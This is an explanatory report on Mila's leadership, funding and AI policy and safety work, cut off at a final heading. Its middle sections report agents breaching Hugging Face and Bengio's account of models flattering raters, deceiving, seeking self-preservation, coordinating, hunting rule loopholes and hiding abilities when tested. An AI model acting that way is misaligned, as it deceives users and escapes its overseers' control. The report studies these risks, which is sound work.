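# Mila's leadership and its work on AI policy and safety

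## What is Mila, and who has led it?

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit research institute in Montreal. It specialises in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. It grew out of the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers. Bengio shared the 2018 A.M. Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for that work, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile by IVADO, a Montreal research consortium that he also advises.

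On its website, Mila traces its origin to 1993, when Bengio founded a research lab. The present institute dates from 2017, when the Université de Montréal and McGill University formed a partnership, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal as close collaborators. Mila also includes professors from Université Laval, Université de Sherbrooke, Concordia University and the École de technologie supérieure. Mila's professors are also professors at other institutions, and Bengio remains on the staff of the Université de Montréal.

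### Size and funding

In the autumn of 2025 Mila had 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers, according to its 2024-25 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*. The faculty had grown by 24% in a year, and about two-thirds of the students came from outside Canada. In September 2025, however, Mila (2025) said it had over 1,500 researchers and called itself the world's largest academic research centre for deep learning. It now reports a total of close to 2,000, which includes "professionals" as well as researchers.

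AI safety is one part of Mila's broad programme. Mila's members published 725 peer-reviewed articles in the year to autumn 2025, and the work it highlighted includes refrigerant design, autism diagnosis and satellite mapping, as well as deepfake detection and the causes of chatbot errors. Mila also has a large business side. It had 176 partner organisations, its researchers had founded 53 startups, and its AI adoption programmes produced 382 projects and engagements in one fiscal year.

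Both levels of government pay for this. Ottawa contributes through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which also funds Mila's two sister institutes, Vector in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. Part of the federal money gives individual professors long-term research funding through Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) awards. In 2024-25, CIFAR renewed the chairs of 14 Mila professors and appointed one new chair holder.

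The federal government added to this in June 2026 with AI for All, its new national strategy. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported three commitments:

- funding for roughly 70 more CIFAR chairs
- C$130 million to commercialise AI research, including support for founders who build startups on research ideas
- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a separate federal body

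None of these sums is Mila's alone. The chairs and the commercialisation money serve all three national institutes, and McLauchlan does not say how they are divided. Some Mila members have already benefited. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* names the roboticist David Meger, an associate member of Mila, and AJung Moon, a core member who works on safety evaluation for robots.

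On 27 February 2026, the Quebec government announced C$36 million specifically for Mila, to strengthen the university research network and to train and attract talent. Mila (2026) also expected the money to speed up business adoption of AI. Ministers spoke of wealth creation, competitiveness and "ethical and responsible" development, but the announcement set nothing aside for safety research. It also did not give the number of years the grant covers, so the annual funding cannot be calculated.

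In 2024-25 Mila raised nearly C$2 million from private donors to support Bengio's international work on AI safety, public policy and risk. Bengio does this work largely under his own name, and it is one of several cases where his activities and Mila's are hard to separate.

### Who decides what

Mila has both a scientific director, who chairs the Scientific Council and sets the strategic direction of research, and a president and chief executive officer, who runs the organisation. The scientific director probably leads more by persuading the professors than by directing them, since they also hold university posts.

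The two lines meet in the executive committee. Mila's *Leadership Team* page from the spring or summer of 2025 shows the president, the interim scientific director and Bengio on the committee with an executive vice-president and five vice-presidents. One of the five is responsible for policy and safety, so Mila's managers, and not only its scientists, deal with governments.

The board of directors sits above them. Its chair is Pierre Boivin, the chancellor of McGill University and vice-chair of the board at the investment firm Claridge, who already chaired Mila's board in 2018. Mila's *Board of Directors* page lists ten other directors. Six hold senior university posts: Frédéric Bouchard and Vincent Poitout at the Université de Montréal, Dominique Bérubé and Alanna Watt at McGill, Maud Cohen at Polytechnique Montréal, and Vincent Aimez at Sherbrooke. The other four are executives: Charles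 Brindamour of the insurer Intact, Renée Laflamme of iA Financial Group, Alexandre Synett of the IT company CGI, and Pape Wade, who founded and runs the company Airudi. Bengio and the institute's two current leaders are not on the board.

Brindamour and Watt are the newest members. Mila (2026) announced their appointment on 23 June 2026 and introduced both as "prominent figures from the business world". That description fits only Brindamour, an actuary by training who has led Intact since 2008. Watt is a neuroscientist who studies the cerebellum and became interim dean of McGill's Faculty of Science in July 2025.

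### The change of scientific director in 2025

Bengio was scientific director until 28 March 2025, when Mila (2025) announced that he would take the new position of Founder and Scientific Advisor and that Laurent Charlin would replace him for the time being.

Bengio said he left the directorship because he had taken up new research and other activities on AI safety in the preceding months and found them "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the role. Mila added that the change would free him for his international work on AI governance. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a separate non-profit for building safer AI, where he is co-chair and scientific director.

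Bengio stayed at Mila but gave up the chair of the Scientific Council and formal responsibility for the direction of research. He remained a member of the council and a core academic member, kept his CIFAR chair, and continued to supervise dozens of graduate students. The announcement placed his new advisory post "within the organization's leadership" but gave it no decision-making powers. He still held the post in February 2026, when he appeared under that title at the announcement of the Quebec grant. His influence at Mila since March 2025 therefore rests on his standing and his vote in the council, and his public statements on AI do not commit the institute as a sitting director's might.

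Charlin is an associate professor of decision sciences at HEC Montréal who works on machine learning, recommender systems and Bayesian statistics. His appointment offered continuity, as he was already a member of the Scientific Council. He had belonged to it since 2017, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila’s interim scientific director* (2025). The board appointed him on the recommendation of a committee used only for the interim post. He was to work with the associate scientific co-directors, the council and the executive team to keep the institute's research organised until a permanent director arrived. He held the post for a little over five months.

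The board gave the search for a permanent leader to a committee of seven. The board and the Scientific Council chose its members, so the researchers had a say in who would select their next leader. Mila planned for the committee to consider Mila's own faculty first and recruit outside only if necessary. Mila did not name the committee members or list the candidates in its announcements.

The committee's work ended with the appointment of Hugo Larochelle, who took office on 2 September 2025. Mila did not disclose which phase of the search led to his appointment, and his position at the time fits either one. He had been running Google's AI research lab in Montreal, which suggests an outside recruit. But he was also an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal, and CIFAR's *Hugo Larochelle* dates his CIFAR chair to 2018. Mila called him a longtime member of its community.

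### Hugo Larochelle

Larochelle comes from the same research circle as his predecessor. He wrote his doctorate under Bengio at the Université de Montréal and was then a postdoctoral fellow under Hinton in Toronto. Mila's current profile of its scientific director, titled *Hugo Larochelle*, credits him with contributions to three ideas now common in AI.

Many AI systems first learn from unlabelled data, and denoising autoencoders are one way to do this. Researchers corrupt an input, such as by blanking out part of an image, and train a network to restore the original. To succeed, the network has to learn the patterns in the data.

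Larochelle also helped to popularise autoregressive modelling with neural networks, through models known as NADE and MADE. An autoregressive model treats a piece of data as a sequence and predicts each element from those before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Large language models generate text on this principle, one word fragment at a time. The remaining contribution is "zero-data learning", now called zero-shot learning, in which a model handles a new task without any training examples of it.

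None of this was safety research, although some of his recent papers come close to it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* addresses a weakness in earlier methods for stopping language models from producing toxic text. Those methods made such text less likely but left traces of it inside the model, which an attacker could revive. Larochelle and his co-authors instead trained the model to move its internal representations of toxic continuations towards those of harmless ones. In their tests, the trained model withstood both jailbreaks and attempts to retrain it to produce toxic text again.

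Another paper, *BRIDGE*, is about measuring AI progress. It estimates the difficulty of benchmark tasks from the pattern of models' successes and failures, then converts that difficulty into the time a human would need. The researchers used this method to reproduce the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of task that models complete half the time doubles about every six months. He has also published work on birdsong, brain imaging and mapping trees by drone, so calling him a safety specialist would be an overstatement.

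Larochelle differs from Bengio more in his career than in his training. He co-founded the startup Whetlab, which Twitter bought in 2015, and worked at Twitter Cortex, the company's AI group. He then led the Montreal lab of Google Brain, which is now part of Google DeepMind. When Pisano welcomed him in September 2025, the welcome cited his "nearly ten years" at some of the world's largest technology companies as an asset.

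He has kept ties to industry since his appointment. Mila states that, alongside the directorship, he is Scientific Lead at Adaption Labs, an AI company, and advises two startups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. It does not give the terms of these roles, such as hours, pay or shares. Outside work is common among professors of machine learning, and Mila encourages its researchers to found companies. Still, he directs research at a publicly funded institute while he helps direct it at a private company, and readers would need to know the terms of his outside roles to judge his independence on AI policy.

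### Valérie Pisano and Benjamin Prud'homme

Valérie Pisano has been Mila's president and CEO through all three scientific directorships. Boivin and Bengio announced her appointment on 3 May 2018, and she took office on 21 May. Her background was in management rather than computer science. She had studied applied economics at HEC Montréal, worked as a consultant at McKinsey & Company, and, since 2016, been Chief Talent Officer of Cirque du Soleil, where she was responsible for 3,500 employees and artists. In Mila (2018), Boivin said the institute's mission would go beyond academic work to include technology transfer and "social dialogue", which helps explain why it chose a manager.

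Pisano still holds the post. Mila's current profile of her, *Valérie Pisano*, also lists her on the boards of LawZero, the retirement-home company Chartwell and the energy company Énergir, and on the prime minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The LawZero seat matters most here because LawZero began at Mila and has Mila as its operating partner. Mila's chief executive therefore helps govern a legally separate organisation.

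Benjamin Prud'homme is the executive most directly responsible for policy and safety. He is a lawyer, and Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme* gives his current title as Vice-President of Policy, Safety and Global Affairs. He is also a director of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Quebec Observatory on Inequalities and Montreal's legal aid organisation, which reflects a background in rights and social justice. He serves on expert networks of the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO.

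His title included the word "Safety" by the summer of 2025 at the latest, since it appears on the leadership page from Charlin's months in office. That October, Mila publicly launched its AI Safety Studio, the team that turns research into safeguards for deployed AI.

His publications show the shift in his work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he and Pisano helped write a white paper on COVI, a proposed contact-tracing app, which dealt at length with privacy and stigma. In 2023 he co-edited *Missing Links in AI Governance* with UNESCO, and he co-leads an international project on diversity and equality in AI. His more recent publications include the first International AI Safety Report and an update to it. Bengio chairs the report, which reviews evidence on advanced AI, and the update covers biological weapons, cyber attacks and the difficulty of overseeing AI systems. His portfolio now includes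 both these safety issues and his earlier concerns.

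## What do Mila's leaders say about AI risk and regulation?

Bengio and Pisano both want governments to regulate AI, and in 2023 they supported the same federal bill. Pisano's warnings have been about disinformation and jobs, while Bengio's main fear is that people will lose control of AI systems. Early in his term, Larochelle talked more about research than about risk. Prud'homme has made few public statements in his own name.

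### The campaign for Canada's AI bill

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. It contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have required the developers and operators of "high-impact" AI systems to address risks of harm and biased output. The original text left the definition of "high-impact" to future regulations. Businesses complained that this was too vague, while digital-rights groups found the bill too narrow.

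In April 2023 Mila organised an open letter that urged MPs to pass AIDA before the summer. BetaKit's *Academics, CEOs push for AI regulation* reported 76 signatories, including Bengio. They argued that a clear law would help Canadian firms prepare for similar rules abroad. They listed discrimination, bias, misinformation, damage to mental health and disruption of the labour market as harms. They expected "other critical risks" to follow as AI grew more powerful, but did not list loss of control.

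A month earlier, Bengio had signed a letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter Mila organised was therefore milder than its director's position.

Mila ran this campaign in close contact with the government. *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Champagne called an "emergency meeting" of his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired. A Mila executive emailed potential signatories that the minister was concerned and had asked for the council's support. The email also named supporters who did not appear on the published letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of National Bank and Cirque du Soleil. A Mila spokesperson said that Hinton had withdrawn and that the organisers had chosen a shorter list drawn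 from the AI sector. Mila was helping a minister whose government partly funds it, so the letter is weaker evidence of independent expert opinion.

In May 2023, Pisano said in The New York Times' *Canada Needs to Hurry on A.I. Oversight, Experts Warn* that regulation was lagging too far behind the technology, and called the gap "really worrisome". She wanted the government to move quickly on C-27. In the meantime, she said, it could require labels on AI-generated text, images and voices to protect the public from dangers such as disinformation during elections.

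Bengio asked for more than this when he testified to the House of Commons industry committee in February 2024. He told MPs that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He supported AIDA "broadly" and said that an imperfect law was better than none. The transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*, contains his main requests:

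- a registry, in force as soon as the law passed, in which developers of systems above a certain level of capability would report their safety measures and assessments
- the addition of national security risks and threats to society to the bill's high-impact categories, such as AI that helps people design weapons or that copies itself against its instructions
- a duty on developers to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system, and even before they finish training it

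The registry was meant to fill the gap before AIDA became enforceable, which Bengio estimated would take about two years. A regulator could also use the reports to set conditions for future permits, so that developers rather than taxpayers would pay to prove their systems safe.

Catherine Régis, a law professor affiliated with Mila, supported a binding law at the same hearing but had other priorities. She wanted the proposed AI commissioner to be more independent of the innovation department, because the government would otherwise both fund the industry and police it. She also asked that companies assess the effects of their systems on human rights.

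Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a member of Champagne's advisory council, had raised the same conflict of interest in 2023. She told Hemmadi that the government had drafted AIDA without consultation and that Canada gained nothing by being first. In April 2024, nearly 60 organisations, companies and experts asked Champagne to withdraw AIDA and consult the public properly, according to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024).

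Many of these critics also wanted AI regulated, but they disagreed with Mila's leaders about whether Parliament should pass a flawed bill and fix it later. The bill failed in January 2025, as Scassa told MPs in testimony published by openparliament.ca, so Parliament never tested Bengio's view that it could improve the rules as the technology changed.

### Why Bengio expects AI agents to misbehave

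Since then Bengio's warnings have become more urgent. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio tried to trace this and similar incidents to the way companies train their models.

His argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so a model that reproduces their patterns reproduces some of those goals as well. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Bengio distinguishes three uses of it:

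- **Reasoning:** the model learns to write out a private chain of thought that helps it reach the right answer on problems with checkable answers.
- **Agentic training:** the model learns to complete tasks in the outside world, for instance by using software or dealing with people.
- **Alignment training:** the model earns rewards for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

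After training ends, a model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded. Bengio describes such a system as goal-seeking, meaning that it estimates the effects of its possible actions and selects those most likely to achieve its goals. Developers never state some of these goals. Alignment training, for example, rewards whatever pleases the raters, and a model can please them by flattering or deceiving them. Larger models with longer training are better at finding effective actions, including unwelcome ones. Bengio therefore predicts what future agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in their place.

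He first applies this to flattery. Raters often score agreeable text above true text, so a model learns to tell people what they want to hear, even when they are deluded or distressed. Self-preservation also needs no explicit instruction. A system can achieve almost any other goal more easily if it stays in operation and controls its surroundings, and human writing is full of examples of self-preservation. Agents with overlapping goals coordinate because each does better by communicating with the others.

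Cheating fits an argument Bengio made in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He describes a developer who gives an AI a goal and a safety rule, written in ordinary language. If the AI cannot easily reach the goal under every reading of the rule, it will search for a reading that permits the goal, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code, and more capable systems will find more loopholes.

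Bengio offers his explanations as hypotheses, and they are hard to tell apart. A model might resist replacement because staying in operation helps it finish a task, or because it is imitating stories about survival. Changing the rewards would address the first cause but might not address the second. He also says that words like "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and don't imply consciousness, and that developers remain accountable for the systems they build. He concludes that misbehaviour could become more severe as AI improves unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

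### Controls like those on nuclear weapons

A few days after the essay, Bengio told the news agency AFP that the world needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. In BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he described agents that could get past any company's cybersecurity and persuade people to act against the common interest. He said that in the longer term AI might be able to act in the physical world without needing humans, and that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

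Bengio had already made the nuclear comparison in 2023, when he supported the six-month pause. In February 2026, he explained in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* that each country wants its rivals to follow rules, so each has an interest in an agreement that binds everyone. States might therefore sign a treaty, but enforcing one would be harder for AI than for warheads, because anyone can copy software and a developer cannot recall a model once its files are public.

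Bengio told Transformer that concentration of power gets too little attention. Companies could use AI to create or protect monopolies, and politicians could use it against their opponents. His case for regulation therefore rests on more than the risk of AI escaping human control.

### Larochelle and Prud'homme

Larochelle set out his priorities in November 2025, two months after he became scientific director. He told Hemmadi (2025) in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* that he was encouraging research he calls "AI and x", where x is another field such as ecology or medicine. He gave the example of a system that identifies and counts trees from drone footage, which could help expose fraud in forest carbon projects.

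He also said that large companies concentrate on scaling up existing model designs, which leaves room for universities to do basic research on training methods that use far less energy and on systems that keep learning. He left Google partly because it had become more reluctant to publish its research and work with academics.

Larochelle discussed policy only briefly in the interview. He wanted to promote AI literacy and responsible adoption, and hoped Canada could lead "in a different way" from Silicon Valley. He was still getting used to advising policymakers, and said he would go where he was invited. His concern about corporate secrecy overlaps with Bengio's concern about concentrated power, but Larochelle framed secrecy as a problem for science.

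Prud'homme appears to have given no personal view on catastrophic risk or Bill C-27 in any published speech, op-ed or parliamentary testimony. The Montreal foreign-affairs forum CORIM interviewed him about Quebec's place in the global AI race, a question of competitiveness. Most of his policy work has been collaborative, including his role in the International AI Safety Report.

### The International AI Safety Report

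The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

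The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It aims to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups.

Malicious use is the best documented risk. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail, fake intimate images and cyberattacks, and state-linked groups also use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

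Malfunctions range from invented facts to loss of control, which the writers defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

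Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI. The writers found no effect on overall employment so far, but they found some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Early evidence also suggested that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

The writers favoured combining several imperfect safeguards over relying on any single one. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary.

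The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the Hugging Face breach. In that incident, agents acted outside their permitted limits, but under the report's definition this would count as loss of control only if people had no clear way to stop them. Bengio's statement that humanity is "losing control" goes further than the report he chaired, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. When he discussed treaties with Transformer, Bengio spoke as a researcher, not as chair.

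Mila had a substantial part in the International AI Safety Report, but the UK government commissioned it and holds the copyright. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) places the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The report's credits also list a secretariat group at Mila, with five people, including Prud'homme, compared with nine at the British institute. Shalaleh Rismani of Mila was one of four core writers, and her colleague Sören Mindermann advised Bengio during the planning.

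The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bias and discrimination were among the main harms in the letter Mila organised in 2023, so the report does not cover everything the institute has sought regulation for.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero is Bengio's attempt at a technical solution. In the launch announcement, quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that he founded the non-profit because leading AI models were showing signs of deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world and make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. It would give the probability that an answer is correct, whereas today's chatbots tend to give a definite answer.

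This design follows from Bengio's diagnosis. If goal-seeking leads to deception and self-preservation, a system without goals should show neither. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk published in April 2025, Bengio (2025) proposed using such systems to monitor AI agents and suggested that they might eventually provide a path to safe agents.

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. For an action *a* and a chosen threshold *t*, the rule is:

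block *a* if P(harm | *a*) > *t*

With a threshold of 1%, for example, the guardrail would block an action with an estimated 3% chance of causing harm. Lowering the threshold would prevent more harm but also block more useful work. At any threshold, the method works only if the probability estimates are accurate, including for plans devised by very capable agents. LawZero has not yet shown this in a finished product, and aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

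LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. On 16 September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany jointly awarded it $300 million, BNN Bloomberg reported. The award came five days after Bengio's essay, in which he called for a different way of training AI. His organisation is building something close to the remedy he recommends, so he has an institutional interest in his own diagnosis.

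Mila incubated LawZero and remains its operating partner, but does not explain that role in its 2024-25 impact report. It is therefore unclear how far the two organisations share staff, premises or money.

### Disagreement from Mila's own faculty

In a 2023 essay, three Mila professors publicly rejected the priority that Bengio gives to the risk of extinction from AI. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, in response to a statement by prominent AI researchers that reducing this risk should be a global priority.

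In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that AI-caused human extinction is possible but consider it very unlikely. They note that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI does none of these on its own because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. In their view, a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve humans until machines could run mines, factories and power plants without them. They add that robotics was advancing slowly, so people would see that point coming and have several chances to intervene.

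They also object to how some people weigh the risk. If a risk's importance equals its harm multiplied by its probability, infinite harm makes any risk overwhelming, however improbable. Richards and his co-authors compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is endless. Governments have limited time and money, they write, and a focus on extinction could draw both away from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. It could also produce bad rules. For instance, limits on open-source AI might reduce the danger of an uncontrolled system but make it harder to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies.

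Bengio answered arguments of this kind in his 2024 essay, addressed to sceptics in general. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say there is nothing to worry about, since nobody knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than humans would behave as intended. Laws and treaties take years to prepare, so waiting for clear warning signs could leave too little time. Robotics might also speed up once AI could do the work of robotics researchers. On the charge of distraction, he argues that a democracy can discuss several problems at once, and points out that people rarely ask campaigners to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child labour.

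That last reply works better for public debate than for budgets, where funding one problem leaves less for others. The incidents of 2026, however, weaken the professors' case for waiting. Agents pursued goals that nobody gave them, and they did so through computer networks, without needing robots or factories. The professors' argument about physical dependence still applies to extinction, but it is much less reassuring about lesser disasters, such as the attack on a banking system that Bengio described to AFP.

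### When does Bengio speak for Mila?

As Mila's scientific director until March 2025, he spoke with some institutional weight. The parliamentary committee listed him under that title in February 2024, while Régis, who is also affiliated with Mila, testified "as an individual". His support for the AIDA bill also matched Mila's public position, expressed in the letter it had organised.

Mila's role in the safety report is less clear. In one part of its 2024-25 impact report, Mila takes credit for "chairing" the first edition, but another passage names Bengio as chair, and its leaders write only of "contributing" in the foreword. "Contributing" is more accurate because Bengio, not the institute, was the chair, although he was still Mila's scientific director when the first edition came out in January 2025.

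Since Yoshua Bengio left the directorship, his forecasts and calls for a treaty have been his own unless Mila publishes them as its position. News coverage often obscures this. In September 2026, *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) still introduced him as Mila's scientific director, almost 18 months after he had left the post. Be Giant's article on Scientist AI attributed the system to Mila ("Mila is building one to be honest"), although LawZero is the developer. Jonathan Barry wrote the article, and someone of that name is also listed among Mila's staff on the safety report's secretariat.

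Mila adds to the confusion by supporting work it does not formally direct. It raises donations for Bengio's international activities, and its media office is a contact on *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release from the chair's office. Donors and governments may reasonably take this as institutional backing for his work. But this support does not commit Larochelle or the faculty to Bengio's predictions, and at least three Mila professors have publicly disagreed with him about extinction.

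## How does Mila try to inform governments?

Mila advises and trains officials, supports researchers who write policy proposals, and has seats on federal advisory bodies, but there is little evidence that its advice has changed a government decision. The best test of its influence is a 2026 brief on chatbots by Helen Hayes, one of its policy fellows, because within months the federal government introduced two bills that resemble her proposals.

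### The AI Policy Fellowship

Mila launched the fellowship in August 2025 to connect AI research with other disciplines and with policymaking. The first cohort had 13 fellows from universities, companies, government and civil society. Each spent six months on one policy question with Mila researchers as advisers. Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global* (2025) gives examples of the fellows' work. Alesia Zhuk, a legal researcher, worked with Catherine Régis and Laurent Charlin on the use of AI in international courts. Maartje Nugteren studied how the European Union's AI Act applies when several AI agents interact.

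The fellows' subjects were much broader than AI safety. Mila's programme for its policy conference lists projects on political persuasion, Indigenous law, mine waste and humanitarian planning in eastern Africa. Zhongtian Sun's project, on detecting deception and misaligned goals in AI agents, came closest to Bengio's concerns.

By late 2025 the fellowship had produced its first policy note, on quantum technology and AI, and Mila planned more than 20 events with the fellows. These figures don't show whether any official used the work.

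### Advice and training for officials

Mila and CIFAR have run AI Insights for Policymakers since 2024. The programme connects public bodies and civil society organisations with AI researchers who can advise them on difficult policy questions. Mila reports that the programme has helped more than 20 organisations, but its impact report gives that figure both for the period since 2024 and for 2025 alone. The report doesn't name the organisations or describe the advice, so outsiders cannot check how the organisations used it.

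Mila has also done some work for or with specific government bodies. Mila and IVADO wrote a guide to AI for Quebec's Ministry of Higher Education. The guide is meant for universities and cégeps, the province's public colleges, and includes a tool they can use to assess how prepared they are. Mila also convened experts with the Department of Canadian Heritage to help shape a strategy on cultural data, including the use of cultural works to train AI. The participants asked for a wider AI strategy for the cultural sector.

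Mila also teaches officials. It gave sessions on bias, generative AI and democracy with the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees. Its custom courses reached 244 people in 2025, including judges, public servants and industry leaders.

Mila's most specific claim of influence is that a joint report by Canada's three national AI institutes informed a guide to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI. The G7 countries welcomed the guide in 2025, during Canada's presidency. Mila does not say which parts of the guide came from the report.

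### The first policy conference

Mila held its first AI Policy Conference on 15 January 2026, where the fellows presented their projects. The speakers included Senator Rosemary Moodie, specialists from the UN and UNESCO, and Karim Bardeesy, parliamentary secretary to the federal industry minister. Prud'homme gave opening and closing remarks and moderated the panel on which Bardeesy discussed how to bring researchers and policymakers closer together.

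In his opening talk, Larochelle argued that policy needs the same commitment to factual truth as science, where evidence can prove claims false. The comparison works well for questions such as whether a rule reduces harm, but it helps less in deciding how much privacy or freedom people should give up for that reduction.

Other speakers had different priorities, according to Mila. Virginia Dignum, who directs the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, wanted governments to judge AI by its social and environmental effects as well as its technical performance. Adio-Adet Dinika, a fellow, said that workers who label data in poorer countries see AI's harms first and that others ignore them. Charlin said "the genie is out of the bottle", so he preferred building robust systems to banning AI tools.

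In its account of the day, Mila reports no joint recommendations or government commitments. The conference probably did more to build contacts than to settle any policy question. A separate event on chatbots and young people's mental health the day before covered the subject of Hayes's brief.

### Helen Hayes's brief on safer chatbots

Hayes is associate director of policy at McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. In *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*, she argues that Canada should regulate how companies design chatbots that children are likely to use. She says removing harmful material afterwards is not enough, because a chatbot produces its replies in real time and adapts them to each user.

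She first cites surveys in which a third of American teenagers said they would rather confide in an AI companion than in a person, and two-thirds of British children said they used chatbots for emotional advice. She also cites investigations that found Meta's chatbots had sexually suggestive conversations with minors and Character.AI allowed role play about suicide. This evidence shows that young people commonly use chatbots for emotional support and that serious failures occur, but it doesn't show how often chatbots harm young users.

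Hayes then identifies two gaps in Canadian law. The federal privacy statute, PIPEDA, is more than two decades old, and she says it excludes inferred data, such as a psychological profile that a company builds from a teenager's conversations. Her reading is open to question, because the definition she quotes covers "information about an identifiable individual" and doesn't mention inferences.

The other gap is in online safety. Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, would have applied to services where users share content with one another, but not to chatbots, because they generate their own content. The bill lapsed in early 2025, along with the privacy reforms in Bill C-27.

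#### The youth assembly

Much of Hayes's evidence comes from Gen(Z)AI, a citizens' assembly for Canadians aged 17 to 23. She led it with Fergus Linley-Mota of Simon Fraser University, and Mila was a partner. Hayes and Linley-Mota chose 100 participants by lottery to reflect the country's regions, languages and population (*Gen(Z)AI*, 2026). The participants met in four cities, with a different subject in each.

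Each forum began with an online day of expert talks, then two days of in-person discussion. Groups of five to seven people listed their values and concerns and noted where these conflicted. They drafted one or two recommendations for each problem, and the whole forum then revised the drafts and voted on them. Afterwards the organisers put the results online, where other young people could rank or challenge them.

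The participants worried that chatbots could make people emotionally dependent, show them harmful content and do too much of their thinking for them. They asked for content filters, controls over how conversational a chatbot is, and an independent body to audit systems and handle complaints.

Hayes presents these as the findings of 100 people, but only the Toronto forum dealt with chatbots. If the organisers divided the participants evenly, about 25 people drafted the recommendations. Most people aged 17 to 23 are adults, while her proposals mainly protect children. The assembly is good evidence of what informed young people want, but not of which safeguards work.

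#### Foreign rules and proposals for Canada

Hayes compares Canada with places that already regulate design. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate people or exploit weaknesses related to age. A British code requires the strongest privacy settings by default on services that children are likely to use. Australia's online safety regulator has classed chatbots and AI companions as high-risk.

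She finds that the stronger systems place duties on developers before release, give children extra protection and have independent regulators. She doesn't report whether these rules have reduced harm, so the comparison shows that her proposals are workable as law, but not that they are effective.

Her main proposal is to revive and extend the two lapsed Canadian bills. Developers would have to assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot and at intervals afterwards. The law would forbid designs that make minors emotionally dependent, such as simulated intimacy. It would treat children's data as sensitive and protect inferences drawn from their conversations. A regulator could inspect a chatbot's design documents and anonymised conversation logs, and order changes.

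### What Ottawa has done since

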